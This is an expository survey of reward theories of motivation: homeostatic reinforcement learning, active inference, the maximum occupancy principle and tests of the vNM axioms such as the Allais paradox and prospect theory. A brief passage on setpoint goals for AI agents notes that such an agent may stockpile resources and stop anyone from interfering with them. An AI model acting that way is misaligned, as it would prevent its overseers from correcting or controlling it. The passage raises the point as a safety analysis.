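Most of the theory's predictions about behaviour depend on the exponents, which Keramati and Gutkin require to satisfy n > m > 1. For a single need, the drive is the deviation from the setpoint raised to the power n/m, so when n > m it rises more and more steeply as the deviation grows. The theory therefore predicts that hungrier animals get more reward from the same meal, as in the first table. Consistent with this, rats work harder for food when they have gone longer without it. Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 paper has m > n instead, which would reverse some of the predictions.

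A steepening drive also makes the agent averse to risk. At an energy level of 60, 20 units of food for certain are worth 1200, while an even chance of 40 units or nothing is worth only 800. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent learned to prefer a compartment with a steady payoff to one with a variable payoff and the same average. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, add that such agents are loss-averse. At a level of 80, gaining 10 units is worth 300 and losing 10 is worth −500. But the theory doesn't explain why people who avoid risk over gains often seek it over losses, and Keramati and Gutkin list this among the patterns that would need a more general drive function.

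The condition m > 1 makes needs interact. Suppose the hungry animal at 60 is also 40 units short of water, with the same exponents. Its drive is √(40⁴ + 40⁴), or about 2263, and 20 units of food reduce it to √(20⁴ + 40⁴), or about 1649. The meal is worth about 614 instead of 1200, because thirst accounts for much of the drive and food does not reduce thirst. If m were 1, the two deficits would contribute to the drive separately, and thirst would not change the value of the meal. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

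Anticipatory behaviour, which Hull's theory could not explain, follows from minimising deviations over time. For example, an animal hears a signal and knows that the cold will soon lower its temperature by 2 degrees. If it does nothing, its deviations will be 0 and then 2. If it first shivers until it is 1 degree too warm, they will be 1 and 1. With a squared drive the second plan is better, since 1² + 1² is less than 2². In general, for an expected fall of l degrees and a squared drive, the best rise beforehand is γl/(1 + γ), which approaches half the fall as γ approaches 1. This result also depends on the exponents. If the drive were the size of the deviation, the early rise would add as much deviation as it later removed, and discounting would make it the worse plan.

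Keramati and Gutkin compared a simulation of this kind with an older experiment in which rats got a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agents could respond to the cue by raising their temperature or by doing nothing. They learned to raise it because this reduced their total deviation over the day, and they overshot in the same way when the ethanol did not come. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can also learn deliberate anticipatory actions, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a signal predicts cold. They contrast this with theories in which anticipation is purely reflexive.

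A learner that has to try everything might die finding out which internal states are fatal. In another simulation, the agent began 30 units from its setpoint and could move one unit up or down on each trial. Over a million trials it never strayed more than 40 units from the setpoint, and among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61. Long runs in one direction are unlikely by chance, and every step outwards brings a small punishment that discourages the next. This protection works only if danger increases gradually and the agent can always step back, so it would not prevent death from a poison that kills at the first dose.

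Some of the theory's predictions differ from those of its competitors. Earlier models multiplied the size of a reward by the level of deprivation, so more food is always better for a hungry animal. On Keramati and Gutkin's account, the value of a meal rises with its size and then falls. At an energy level of 80, a meal of 20 units is worth 400, one of 40 is worth nothing, and one of 50 is worth −500. The predictions also differ when the reward for pressing a lever drops from 1 gram of food to 0.125 grams after an hour. An animal that responds only when its energy falls below a threshold should switch directly to a faster, steady rate. Keramati and Gutkin's agent waits its usual interval, gets an eighth of what it expected, and presses in a quick burst to make up the difference before settling into the faster rate.

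The theory needs an extra assumption to explain overeating. Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward of very tasty food, whatever the animal's internal state. With a squared drive, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K), where K is the energy in each portion. If T = 400 and K = 20, an animal with a setpoint of 100 behaves as though it were 110. The simulated agents ate past their original setpoint. But T rewards the animal without reducing any drive, as Hull's critics said food could. Adding it also means that maximising reward is no longer equivalent to keeping the internal state stable.

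### Continuous time, fever and robots

In the original simulations, the agent's internal state stayed the same unless it acted or the experimenter intervened. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, model a body that keeps changing even at rest. They define reward as the rate at which the drive is falling and derive

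V = d + ln(γ)J,

where V is the discounted return, d is the present drive and J is the discounted total of future drive. Since ln(γ) is negative for γ below 1, the largest V again goes with the smallest J.

Their simulated agent lived in a square containing two resources, with setpoints of 1 and 2, and had to rest when its muscles tired and sleep when it had been awake too long. It knew its own drive but had to learn how its body worked and where the resources were. It kept the first resource near its setpoint after about 6,000 steps and began to approach the second setpoint by 8,000. Early in training, however, both levels fell below zero. A real animal would presumably have died, so the safety of Keramati and Gutkin's agent does not carry over to an agent that must search for what it needs.

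Yoshida and colleagues recast the theory as a problem in control engineering, in which an animal forages for the means to control its internal state instead of for rewards. The internal variables may affect one another. During an infection, for example, a rise in body temperature increases the deviation in temperature but helps the immune system return to normal. A fever may therefore reduce the total deviation in the long run, although an agent that looked only at the next step would never run one. Yoshida and colleagues also review versions that use deep learning, some of which learn from camera images and control continuous movements, and one that runs on a physical robot.

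### A special case of reward maximisation

Homeostatic reinforcement learning fits within Sutton's reward hypothesis. Keramati and Gutkin include the internal state in the learner's state and then apply standard methods. The reward is Markov because it depends only on the internal state before and after the latest step. Keramati and Gutkin admit that combining every internal state with every external one makes the learning problem impractically large, unless the learner uses the fact that its hunger doesn't change the layout of the world.

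Since the agent maximises an average return, its choices between lotteries over whole histories of its internal state obey the vNM axioms. The theory can explain why an animal prefers food in the morning and water in the afternoon, but not choices that violate independence while the animal's needs stay the same.

The theory does compete with two narrower views, that the environment supplies the reward and that animals maximise some external quantity such as food. It also offers a solution to Juechems and Summerfield's reward paradox, because the animal calculates its reward from its own state. A reviewer of Keramati and Gutkin's paper asked whether this was "simply a form of utility". It is, but whether we can identify this utility without watching the animal choose, as critics of reward maximisation ask, depends on where the drive function comes from.

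### Where the drive function comes from

In *The Homeostatic Logic of Reward*, Morville, Friston and colleagues (2018) argue that applications of control theory and reinforcement learning to homeostasis rest on implausible assumptions. They object to circular definitions, unprincipled drive functions and theories that ignore how quickly the environment can change. They favour active inference, a theory Friston developed.

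The equivalence between reward and stability does not answer the objection that the drive is unprincipled, because the proof uses no biology. It would work equally well if D measured the distance from a high level of cocaine in the blood. We can even turn an ordinary reward into a drive. Suppose a game-playing program receives a reward of at most 10 that depends only on the state it reaches, and define its drive as 10 minus that reward. By Keramati and Gutkin's identity, maximising the discounted sum of reductions in this drive is the same as maximising the original discounted reward, so the program would count as homeostatic, with a reward of 10 as its setpoint.

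Keramati and Gutkin wanted to avoid another circular definition, in which animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek. They answer that we can observe physiological stability. This works well for some setpoints. For example, we can find the temperature a body defends by measuring when it sweats and shivers, without offering the animal any choice. The exponents m and n are harder to justify. One reviewer called such parameters ad hoc, and another suspected that Keramati and Gutkin had tuned them to get the results they wanted. If we choose m and n because they produce risk aversion, the theory describes risk aversion without explaining it.

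Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution determines the drive. They set

D(H) = −ln p(H), up to a constant,

where p(H) is the probability of finding a member of the species in internal state H once evolution has settled on a range of viable states. Rare states have a high drive and common ones a low drive. This would let us estimate the drive by measuring many animals. However, how often animals are hungry depends on the food supply as well as on what is good for them, and after a long famine the commonest state could be an unhealthy one.

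It might be better to base the drive on the chance of survival. *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control* (Hulme, Morville and Gutkin, 2019), a review by one of the theory's founders and two of its critics, proposes survival constraints and active inference as ways around the theory's problems. If we knew how the risk of death changes with temperature or stored energy, we could work out the shape of the drive in advance and then test it against the animal's choices. That shape may not be a smooth curve. Juechems and Summerfield mention birds that forage more riskily at dusk because they need enough energy to survive a cold night. A squared drive makes the agent avoid risk at every energy level, so explaining the birds' behaviour requires something more, such as a drive that rises sharply at the point of starvation.

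Some physiologists doubt that the body contains setpoints. On their view, a stable body weight may be only a "settling point", where the processes that raise and lower it happen to balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that we can describe such a system mathematically as though it had a setpoint and a drive. But we could describe a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl in the same way, so the description does not establish that the animal's brain calculates a drive or learns from its reduction.

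The theory also covers only part of motivation. Keramati and Gutkin accept that survival is a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their young. They leave open how to extend the theory to social rewards and novelty, which don't correspond to any obvious regulated quantity.

### Setpoints for money and careers

Juechems and Summerfield extend the theory to goals that people learn. They suggest that a person has desired levels of things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status, just as they do of food and water. Progress towards any of these levels is rewarding, and a person feels well when all of them are roughly in balance.

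Juechems and Summerfield illustrate the difference with a student choosing a career. A planner who maximises reward would have to compare an enormous number of possible futures. They propose that the student instead adopts the goal of becoming a lawyer, then uses it to make smaller decisions, such as whether to study or go out with friends. This makes the later decisions easier but leaves the choice of goal unexplained. They acknowledge that if reward is progress towards a goal, it is circular to say that people choose goals for their reward. They suggest that some goals are steps towards simpler needs, that others come from friends or advertising, and that the process is partly arbitrary.

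Juechems and Summerfield's evidence includes the finding that New York taxi drivers tended to stop work once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. A driver who maximised income would work longer on good days and go home early on bad ones. Yet they concede that gaining wealth does not always reduce the desire for more.

Juechems and Summerfield also describe an experiment in which people managed a virtual zoo. On each trial, participants chose between offers of lions and elephants, and their pay depended on whichever species their zoo had fewer of. They took account of the size of the offers and the imbalance in their zoo. People trying to keep two quantities in balance would be expected to do this, but an ordinary reward maximiser would have done much the same, because the payment rule rewarded balance. A stronger test would pay for the total number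 of animals and see whether people still tried to even them up. Juechems and Summerfield note a related limitation, that both species ultimately turned into money. They also accept that people do some things simply because they like them, such as taking another bite of dessert when they are full.

### Setpoint goals for AI agents

Some writers on AI safety want to give artificial agents goals of this kind. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an online essay, argues that an agent which aims to keep quantities within a healthy range would be safer than one which tries to maximise some quantity, because once it had enough, it would gain little from more resources or power. The essay also treats hunger as proof that a simple controller can change what an intelligent creature wants without retraining it. An agent might learn a separate value estimate for each of several rewards, and an outside controller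 could then adjust their weights as needs changed. One commenter objected that blending policies can go badly wrong, since averaging a left turn and a right turn at a junction means driving straight on. Another asked why ordinary reinforcement learning could not achieve the same result if the state included how full the stomach was. The essayist agreed that it could, but replied that animals can change their behaviour at once when they enter a state of need they have never experienced.

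A bounded goal does not guarantee modest behaviour. An agent that minimises all its future deviations from its setpoints has a reason to stockpile supplies against a shortage and to stop anyone from interfering with them, even when its present needs are fully met. How much it does so depends on how easily it can stay at its setpoints and how heavily it discounts the future.

Researchers have begun to study how such agents treat one another. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), simulated agents earn reward by reducing their own drive, and in one condition each can also observe its partner's internal state. The simulations also make it harder for an agent to look after itself as its condition worsens. Yoshida and colleagues cite earlier work of this type as a sign that agents which track each other's drives may come to help each other. *On the possibility of deep alignment*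 (2025) argues that reward functions borrowed from biology capture only half of motivation, because living systems fundamentally maximise entropy, a measure of disorder, rather than reward. They do so under constraints that, on this account, play a role like that of reward.

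## The case for explaining behaviour without reward

Homeostatic reinforcement learning changes where reward comes from, but the animal still maximises it. Two other theories drop reward as the goal. In active inference, an agent acts so that its observations match the ones it expects. Under the maximum occupancy principle, an agent seeks the greatest variety of future actions and states. It eats only because it needs energy to keep moving.

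Both theories rely on entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over a set of outcomes. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is 0 when one outcome is certain, about 0.69 for a fair coin and about 2.20 for nine equally likely outcomes.

### Active inference

An active-inference agent has a model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations. It uses the model to infer the current state of the world and predict the results of each plan. The model also includes the agent's goal. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) explains that preferred outcomes are prior beliefs, so the agent prefers the outcomes it expects. For example, an animal that maintains a body temperature of 37°C has a model in which readings near 37°C are likely and a reading of 30°C is very unlikely. When it gets cold, it can bring its readings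 back towards 37°C by finding shelter.

The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, G. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the most common form:

G = −E[ln P(o)] − E[KL(Q(s|o) ‖ Q(s))].

Here o is what the agent will observe, s is the hidden state, P is the distribution of preferred observations and Q is the agent's prediction under the plan. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is low when the plan leads to preferred observations. The second term is the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state. This term is subtracted, so more information makes a plan better.

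The same quantity can be split in another way:

G = KL(Q(o) ‖ P(o)) + E[H(o|s)].

The first part, risk, is the distance between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. The second, ambiguity, is high when the same state could produce many different observations, as in fog. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) subtracts a third term, novelty, which measures how much the agent expects to learn about the model's parameters, such as how often a feeder gives food.

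Minimising risk can lead to different choices from maximising reward. Suppose an agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to warmth and 0.1 to cold, and it can see its surroundings perfectly, so that only risk matters. One shelter is certain to be warm, which gives a risk of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. Another is warm with a probability of 0.9, which matches the preferences exactly and gives a risk of 0. The agent chooses the second shelter, whereas any reward maximiser that prefers warmth to cold would choose the first.

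### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, work out when the two approaches agree. They build the preferences from a reward function R by setting

P(s) ∝ exp(λR(s)),

where a larger λ concentrates the preferences on the most rewarding states. If warmth has a reward of 1 and cold 0, the preferences in the shelter example correspond to λ ≈ 2.2. The agent switches to the shelter that is certain to be warm once λ exceeds about 3.25. Da Costa and colleagues prove that as λ grows without limit, any sequence of actions that minimises G also maximises expected reward. If several sequences do equally well and the agent can observe the state, it picks the one with the most varied future states.

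However, the best fixed sequence of actions may be worse than a plan that responds to events. Suppose a corridor leads at random to one of two rooms, with food behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. An agent that must choose its door before entering the corridor gets food half the time, so it would prefer another route with a 60% chance of food. An agent that can wait to see the room always gets food by taking the corridor. The standard form of active inference scores fixed sequences, and Da Costa and colleagues show that it is guaranteed to maximise reward only when planning one step ahead. A recursive form called sophisticated inference, in which the agent takes account of how it will respond to later observations, is guaranteed to maximise reward over any finite number of steps. Both results assume that the agent knows how its environment works and infers the environment's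 state exactly.

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, distinguish planning objectives by their entropy terms. A planner without the terms specific to active inference maximises expected reward. Adding a bonus for the entropy of the next state makes it minimise risk, and adding terms for the entropy of observations gives the full expected free energy. In three small grid worlds where gathering information was useful, the full version outperformed planners that lacked some of these terms.

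A reward maximiser can also value information, since knowing where the food is leads to more food. Wei compares expected free energy with the best possible policy for a reward maximiser that can't see the whole state. A planner that ignores what it will learn later undervalues gathering information, and the information term in expected free energy helps to correct this. On this account, expected free energy approximates ideal reward maximisation. The correction is imperfect because the term counts all information about the state, including information that will never affect a decision. Wei notes that the term may distract the agent from collecting reward.

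In practice, the approaches often overlap. According to *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026), agents that learn their models with neural networks and plan with expected free energy use reward as the preference, and some drop the information terms when a reward is present.

Whether active inference explains behaviour without reward depends partly on where the preference distribution P comes from. Da Costa and colleagues point out that the logarithm of a preference distribution can be read as a reward function, and vice versa. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, notes that some researchers specify P by hand, while others take it from the states an organism must stay in to survive. If a researcher chooses P by hand, Morville and colleagues' complaint about unprincipled drive functions also applies to active inference. If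 P describes viable bodily states, −ln P is the drive that Keramati and Gutkin proposed, and the two theories differ mainly in their entropy terms.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose a theory with no preferred states. Their agent maximises

V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [αH(A|sₜ) + βH(S′|sₜ,aₜ)],

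starting from state s. H(A|sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's own choice of action, and H(S′|sₜ,aₜ) is the entropy of the state that follows. The weights α and β set how much each counts, and γ is the discount factor. An agent does well by choosing unpredictably in places with many available actions and, if β is above 0, by going where the results of its actions are uncertain.

Death has a value of 0 because a dead agent has only one "action", staying dead. This is enough to make the agent look for food. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.99, an agent that could choose freely among nine actions forever would have a value of about 2.20/0.01 = 220. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(γV′/α), where V′ is the expected value of the next state. If one step leads to food and a long life and another to immediate starvation, the agent is practically certain to take the first.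 When its energy store is full, neighbouring squares have almost the same value, so it wanders nearly at random.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the use of entropy from four conditions on C(p), the amount of "occupancy" an agent gains from a transition of probability p.

1. The gain depends only on p.
2. Less likely transitions bring a larger gain.
3. The slope of C is continuous.
4. The expected occupancy of a two-step path is that of the first step plus the average occupancy of the second.

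They prove that only C(p) = −k ln p, with k > 0, satisfies all four conditions. The logarithm meets the last condition because it turns products into sums. If the first step has probability 1/2 and the second 1/4, the path has probability 1/8, and ln 8 = ln 2 + ln 4. The average of −k ln p over all possible transitions is k times their entropy.

These conditions define how to measure occupancy, but they don't give an agent a reason to maximise it. They also don't support unequal weights. The probability of a transition is the probability of the action multiplied by the probability of its result, so −k ln p gives the entropy of actions and the entropy of results the same weight. Yet in most of the simulations β is 0, so only the entropy of actions counts.

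### What the simulated agents did

In the first simulation, the agent moved around four connected rooms, each with food in one corner. Each step used one unit of energy. The occupancy agent explored all four rooms and went straight to food when its energy ran low. An agent that maximised food spent most of its time near one food source, while an agent that moved at random starved before exploring much of the arena. To make the comparison fairer, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had the food maximiser take random actions just often enough to live as long on average as the occupancy agent.

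They then made one room noisy, so that an agent inside it moved at random whichever action it chose. With β above 0, the noise attracted the agent, but a sufficiently far-sighted agent spent less time there because it couldn't reliably reach food.

In another simulation, a mouse had to get food while a cat chased it. The occupancy-maximising mouse led the cat around an obstacle and then ate, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse that earned a reward of 1 for each step it survived went clockwise about 90% of the time. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a moving cart, the occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side, while the survival-rewarded agent held it nearly vertical. A simulated four-legged robot with no external reward learned to walk, jump and spin, while one rewarded for survival spent long periods in one place.

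Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also describe a basic form of altruism. An agent could press a lever to open or close a fence that confined its pet. With β = 0 it left the fence open about half the time, and with β = 1 almost all the time. But the pet's position was part of the agent's state, so letting the pet wander increased the entropy that the agent was maximising. The same agent would release anything that moved unpredictably, whether or not the thing released benefited.

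These results show that complex behaviour can arise without a reward for any particular task. A reward of 1 for staying alive gives an agent no reason to vary its methods, so the results don't show that reward maximisers in general must behave monotonously. The designer also still has to decide which states count as death and which actions are available in each place. The number of actions matters a great deal. If the agent's score were the entropy of its choices minus the highest entropy possible in that state, its best policy would be to choose uniformly everywhere, and it would walk at random even towards death.

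The theory makes the distinctive prediction that behaviour stays variable after an animal has learned its environment. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues cite evidence that mice still make occasional random choices in simple tasks after long training, and that adult male songbirds sing more variably alone than during courtship. The songbird evidence suggests that animals control some of their variability. That variability could still help the birds gain reward, for instance if practising alone improves their song.

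### The comparison with empowerment

Empowerment, another proposal for motivation without external reward, measures how much control an agent has over what it will observe. Formally, it is

max I(A;O) = max [H(O) − H(O|A)],

where I(A;O) is the information that the agent's actions A carry about its later observations O, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. Suppose four buttons each take an agent to a different room. Its empowerment is ln 4, or about 1.39. If every button sends it to a random room, its empowerment is 0, although the variety of actions and rooms is as large as before.

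Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the three theories in the four rooms and on the cart. The empowerment agent moved between the food and the middle of a room, from which it could reach many places. On the cart it kept the pole near vertical, where small pushes have large effects. The active-inference agent also kept to a small range of behaviour. The researchers proved that its best policy is random only when breaking ties, and that in a deterministic environment it acts like an agent rewarded for staying alive. Two of the researchers had reported similar results in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (2023).

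Kiefer objects that these tests put active inference at a disadvantage. The agents could see the whole state, so they had no ambiguity to reduce and nothing hidden to discover. Some versions of active inference minimise a "generalised free energy", which includes a bonus for the entropy of the agent's policy. The proof that active inference leads to deterministic behaviour therefore applies to the version tested but not to all versions.

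Kiefer also questions the treatment of death as a state of zero entropy. A dead body decays and its physical entropy rises, so an agent that wanted only entropy should find death attractive. To avoid this, the model must separate the agent from its environment and count only what happens while the agent can act. The problem is serious when β is above 0. When β is 0, only the agent's choices count, and a dead agent makes none. Even then, Kiefer argues, dividing the world into actions and states builds in a reason to survive.

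### Entropy and the independence axiom

In both theories, the agent still optimises a single number summed over time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call their quantity an "intrinsic" reward, meaning one that depends on the agent's policy or on the transition probabilities, whereas an extrinsic reward depends on neither. Their claim to abandon reward maximisation therefore applies only to extrinsic reward.

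The difference matters for the vNM axioms because an agent that gets a bonus for the entropy of its choice seems to violate independence. Suppose it can press either of two buttons, each worth 10. Always pressing the same button scores 10, but pressing each with probability 1/2 scores 10 + ln 2, about 10.69. Like Machina's mother with her coin toss, the agent prefers a mixture to either of two equally good options. No ordinary Markov reward could express this preference.

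*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) removes this conflict by distinguishing chance from choice. The vNM axioms, including independence, apply only to lotteries over plans in which the agent's own actions are not random. If a machine presses one of the two buttons at random, the result is worth 10, as independence requires. If the agent presses one, it has the option of pressing the other, and Pitis allows this option to have its own value.

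Other axioms determine how much the option is worth. The relative probability of two actions must depend only on the difference in their values, not on what else is available. The probability of an action must depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action disappeared. Better actions must be more likely, and improving an action must never make the whole choice worse. Pitis proves that, with at least three actions, these requirements hold if and only if

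π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/α) and V = Σ π(a)Q(a) + αH(π),

where π(a) is the probability of action a, Q(a) is its value and α is a positive constant. This is the Boltzmann, or softmax, policy, which reinforcement-learning researchers already use widely.

The proof first shows that the ratio of two actions' probabilities must be some function ψ of the difference in their values. For actions a, b and c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c is the ratio of a to c, so ψ(x)ψ(y) = ψ(x + y). Only an exponential function satisfies this and increases with the difference. The next step shows that removing an action of probability p must reduce the total value by −α ln(1 − p). For example, with α = 1, three actions worth 10 each have a total value of 10 + ln 3, or about 11.10. Removing one leaves 10.69, and the loss of 0.41 is −ln(1 − 1/3). Adding up such losses produces the entropy bonus.

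One axiom links an action's probability to the loss from removing it. Pitis calls this a strong assumption, and assumes that choice has value in itself. The axiom about relative probabilities also fails when actions are near-duplicates. If a language model has eleven equally good responses and ten are paraphrases of one another, it will give one of those ten about 91% of the time. The maximum occupancy principle has the same problem, because a room with ten identical levers offers more "variety" than a room with two different ones unless someone decides to count the ten levers as one action.

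With β = 0, the maximum occupancy principle follows Pitis's equations with every ordinary reward set to 0. All plans without random choices then have the same value, even if one ends in a feast and another in starvation. The agent satisfies the vNM axioms only because it is indifferent between all such plans. Its preferences all come from the value of having a choice, which Pitis's axioms assume but do not explain.

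Agents that value randomness in the environment violate independence even in Pitis's restricted form, which applies to chance but not to choice. With β above 0, an occupancy agent would rather have a machine send it to one of two equally good rooms at random than go to either for certain. The active-inference agent that preferred a 90% chance of warmth to certain warmth has the same kind of preference.

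## Whether people's choices break the axioms

Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have used pairs of choices to test the vNM axioms, and many people give answers that no utility function fits. Researchers still disagree about how common these violations are and whether they reflect people's preferences or are mistakes.

### The Allais paradox

Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. The chooser draws one of a hundred tickets from a box, and the ticket determines the prize, in millions of francs. People first choose between gambles A and B, then between C and D.

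| Ticket | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2–11 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| 12–100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Many people choose A, which guarantees 100 million, over B. They then choose D, a 10% chance of 500 million, over C, an 11% chance of 100 million. A preference for A over B requires

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0). A preference for D over C requires

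0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) gives 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100). The two results contradict each other, so no utilities fit both choices, however cautious or greedy the person is.

The pattern violates the independence axiom. A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. If we change the prize on those tickets from 100 million to nothing, A becomes C and B becomes D. Independence requires the chooser to ignore a prize that both options share. Economists call this pattern the common-consequence effect.

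Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used smaller hypothetical sums in their 1979 paper on prospect theory. They asked 72 people to choose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Of these, 82% took the certain sum. But 83% chose a 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400.

### The common-ratio effect

Another of Kahneman and Tversky's tests multiplies the probabilities of winning by the same number.

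| Safer option | Riskier option | Chose safer | Chose riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% | 65% |

The lower row offers the same prizes as the upper row, with every chance of winning divided by four. If we set u(0) at 0, someone who takes the certain 3,000 has u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). Dividing by four gives 0.25u(3,000) > 0.2u(4,000), so that person should also take the 25% chance of 3,000. But 80% of the participants chose the safer option in the upper row and only 35% did in the lower row, so at least 45% must have broken this rule.

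### Ellsberg's urns

In the vNM theorem, the chooser knows the probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which people know only some of them. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People can bet $100 on red or on black, and many prefer red. They can also bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", and many prefer "black or yellow".

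Each preference makes sense alone, because the chosen bet has a known chance of winning. But nobody who assigns probabilities to the colours and prefers a higher chance of $100 can hold both. Preferring red to black implies that the probability of black is below 1/3, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black is more likely than red, so its probability is above 1/3.

People prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, whichever colour they bet on. These choices conflict with Savage's axioms, which derive probabilities from preferences, but not with von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They matter to any account of real behaviour because people seldom know the odds outside casinos and laboratories.

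### Cycles

Evidence that people break transitivity is weaker. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky used five gambles with these chances of winning:

| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |

Tversky showed the chances as shaded sectors of a wheel, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, and printed the prizes as numbers. He expected people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better chance when comparing the two ends of the row. Someone who always does this prefers each gamble to the one on its right, yet prefers the last to the first. Tversky screened 18 students, selected eight who seemed prone to this pattern, and gave them each pair twenty times, and most of the eight showed it.

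However, nobody chose the same way all twenty times, so Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that this definition can produce a cycle even if the person's preferences are always transitive. Suppose someone's ranking of x, y and z changes from moment to moment, and is equally often x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. Each ranking is transitive, but the person chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two thirds of the time.

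They propose a stricter test. Any transitive ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z, so a person whose rankings are always transitive must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

In the example, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so the choices pass the test. If each choice in the cycle had a frequency of 0.8, the left side would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and no mixture of transitive rankings could explain the choices. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and data from more than twenty other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the data sets were consistent with transitive preferences. These results don't show that people are always transitive, because a person with a few intransitive rankings among many transitive ones could pass the test. But intransitivity is much less well established than the violations of independence.

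### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky designed prospect theory to describe such choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) revised it into the version that economists now mostly use. It replaces utility with a value function v, which applies to gains and losses instead of total wealth:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

The estimates for the median participant were α = β = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. Because the exponents are below 1, each extra dollar matters slightly less as a gain or loss grows. The factor λ represents loss aversion. With these estimates, a loss of $100 weighs as much as a gain of about $250.

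Evidence also supports the distinction between gains and wealth. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine having received 1,000 and to choose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. A second group imagined having received 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were therefore choosing between a total of 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. In the group that faced gains, 84% took the certain option, and in the group that faced losses, 69% took the gamble.

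The other change is probability weighting. For gains, the weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1−p)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

| p | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w(p) | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.195 | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.607 | 0.912 | 1 |

People give small chances too much weight and large ones too little. For a lottery with only gains, Tversky and Kahneman's formula has the same form as Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, with v in place of u and w in place of r. Both start with the worst outcome and add weighted improvements. But Tversky and Kahneman use their formula to describe how people choose, while Buchak proposes hers as a standard of rationality.

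The common-ratio effect follows. If v(3,000) is 1, then v(4,000) is about 1.29. An 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.607 × 1.29 = 0.78, less than the value of 1 for the certain 3,000. A 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.261 × 1.29 = 0.34, more than the 0.29 for a 25% chance of 3,000.

In the Allais paradox, set the value of 100 million at 1 and write k for the value of 500 million. Expected-utility theory requires k to be below 1.1 for A to beat B, and above 1.1 for D to beat C. Under prospect theory, A beats B if

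1 > 0.912 + 0.186(k − 1),

which holds for k below about 1.47. D beats C if 0.186k > 0.195, which holds for k above about 1.05. Anyone whose k lies between these limits shows the Allais pattern. The difference comes from ticket 1. Winning 100 million on that ticket instead of nothing raises the chance of a prize from 0.99 to 1 in the choice between A and B, which adds 0.088 to its weight. In the choice between C and D, it raises the chance from 0.10 to 0.11, which adds only 0.009.

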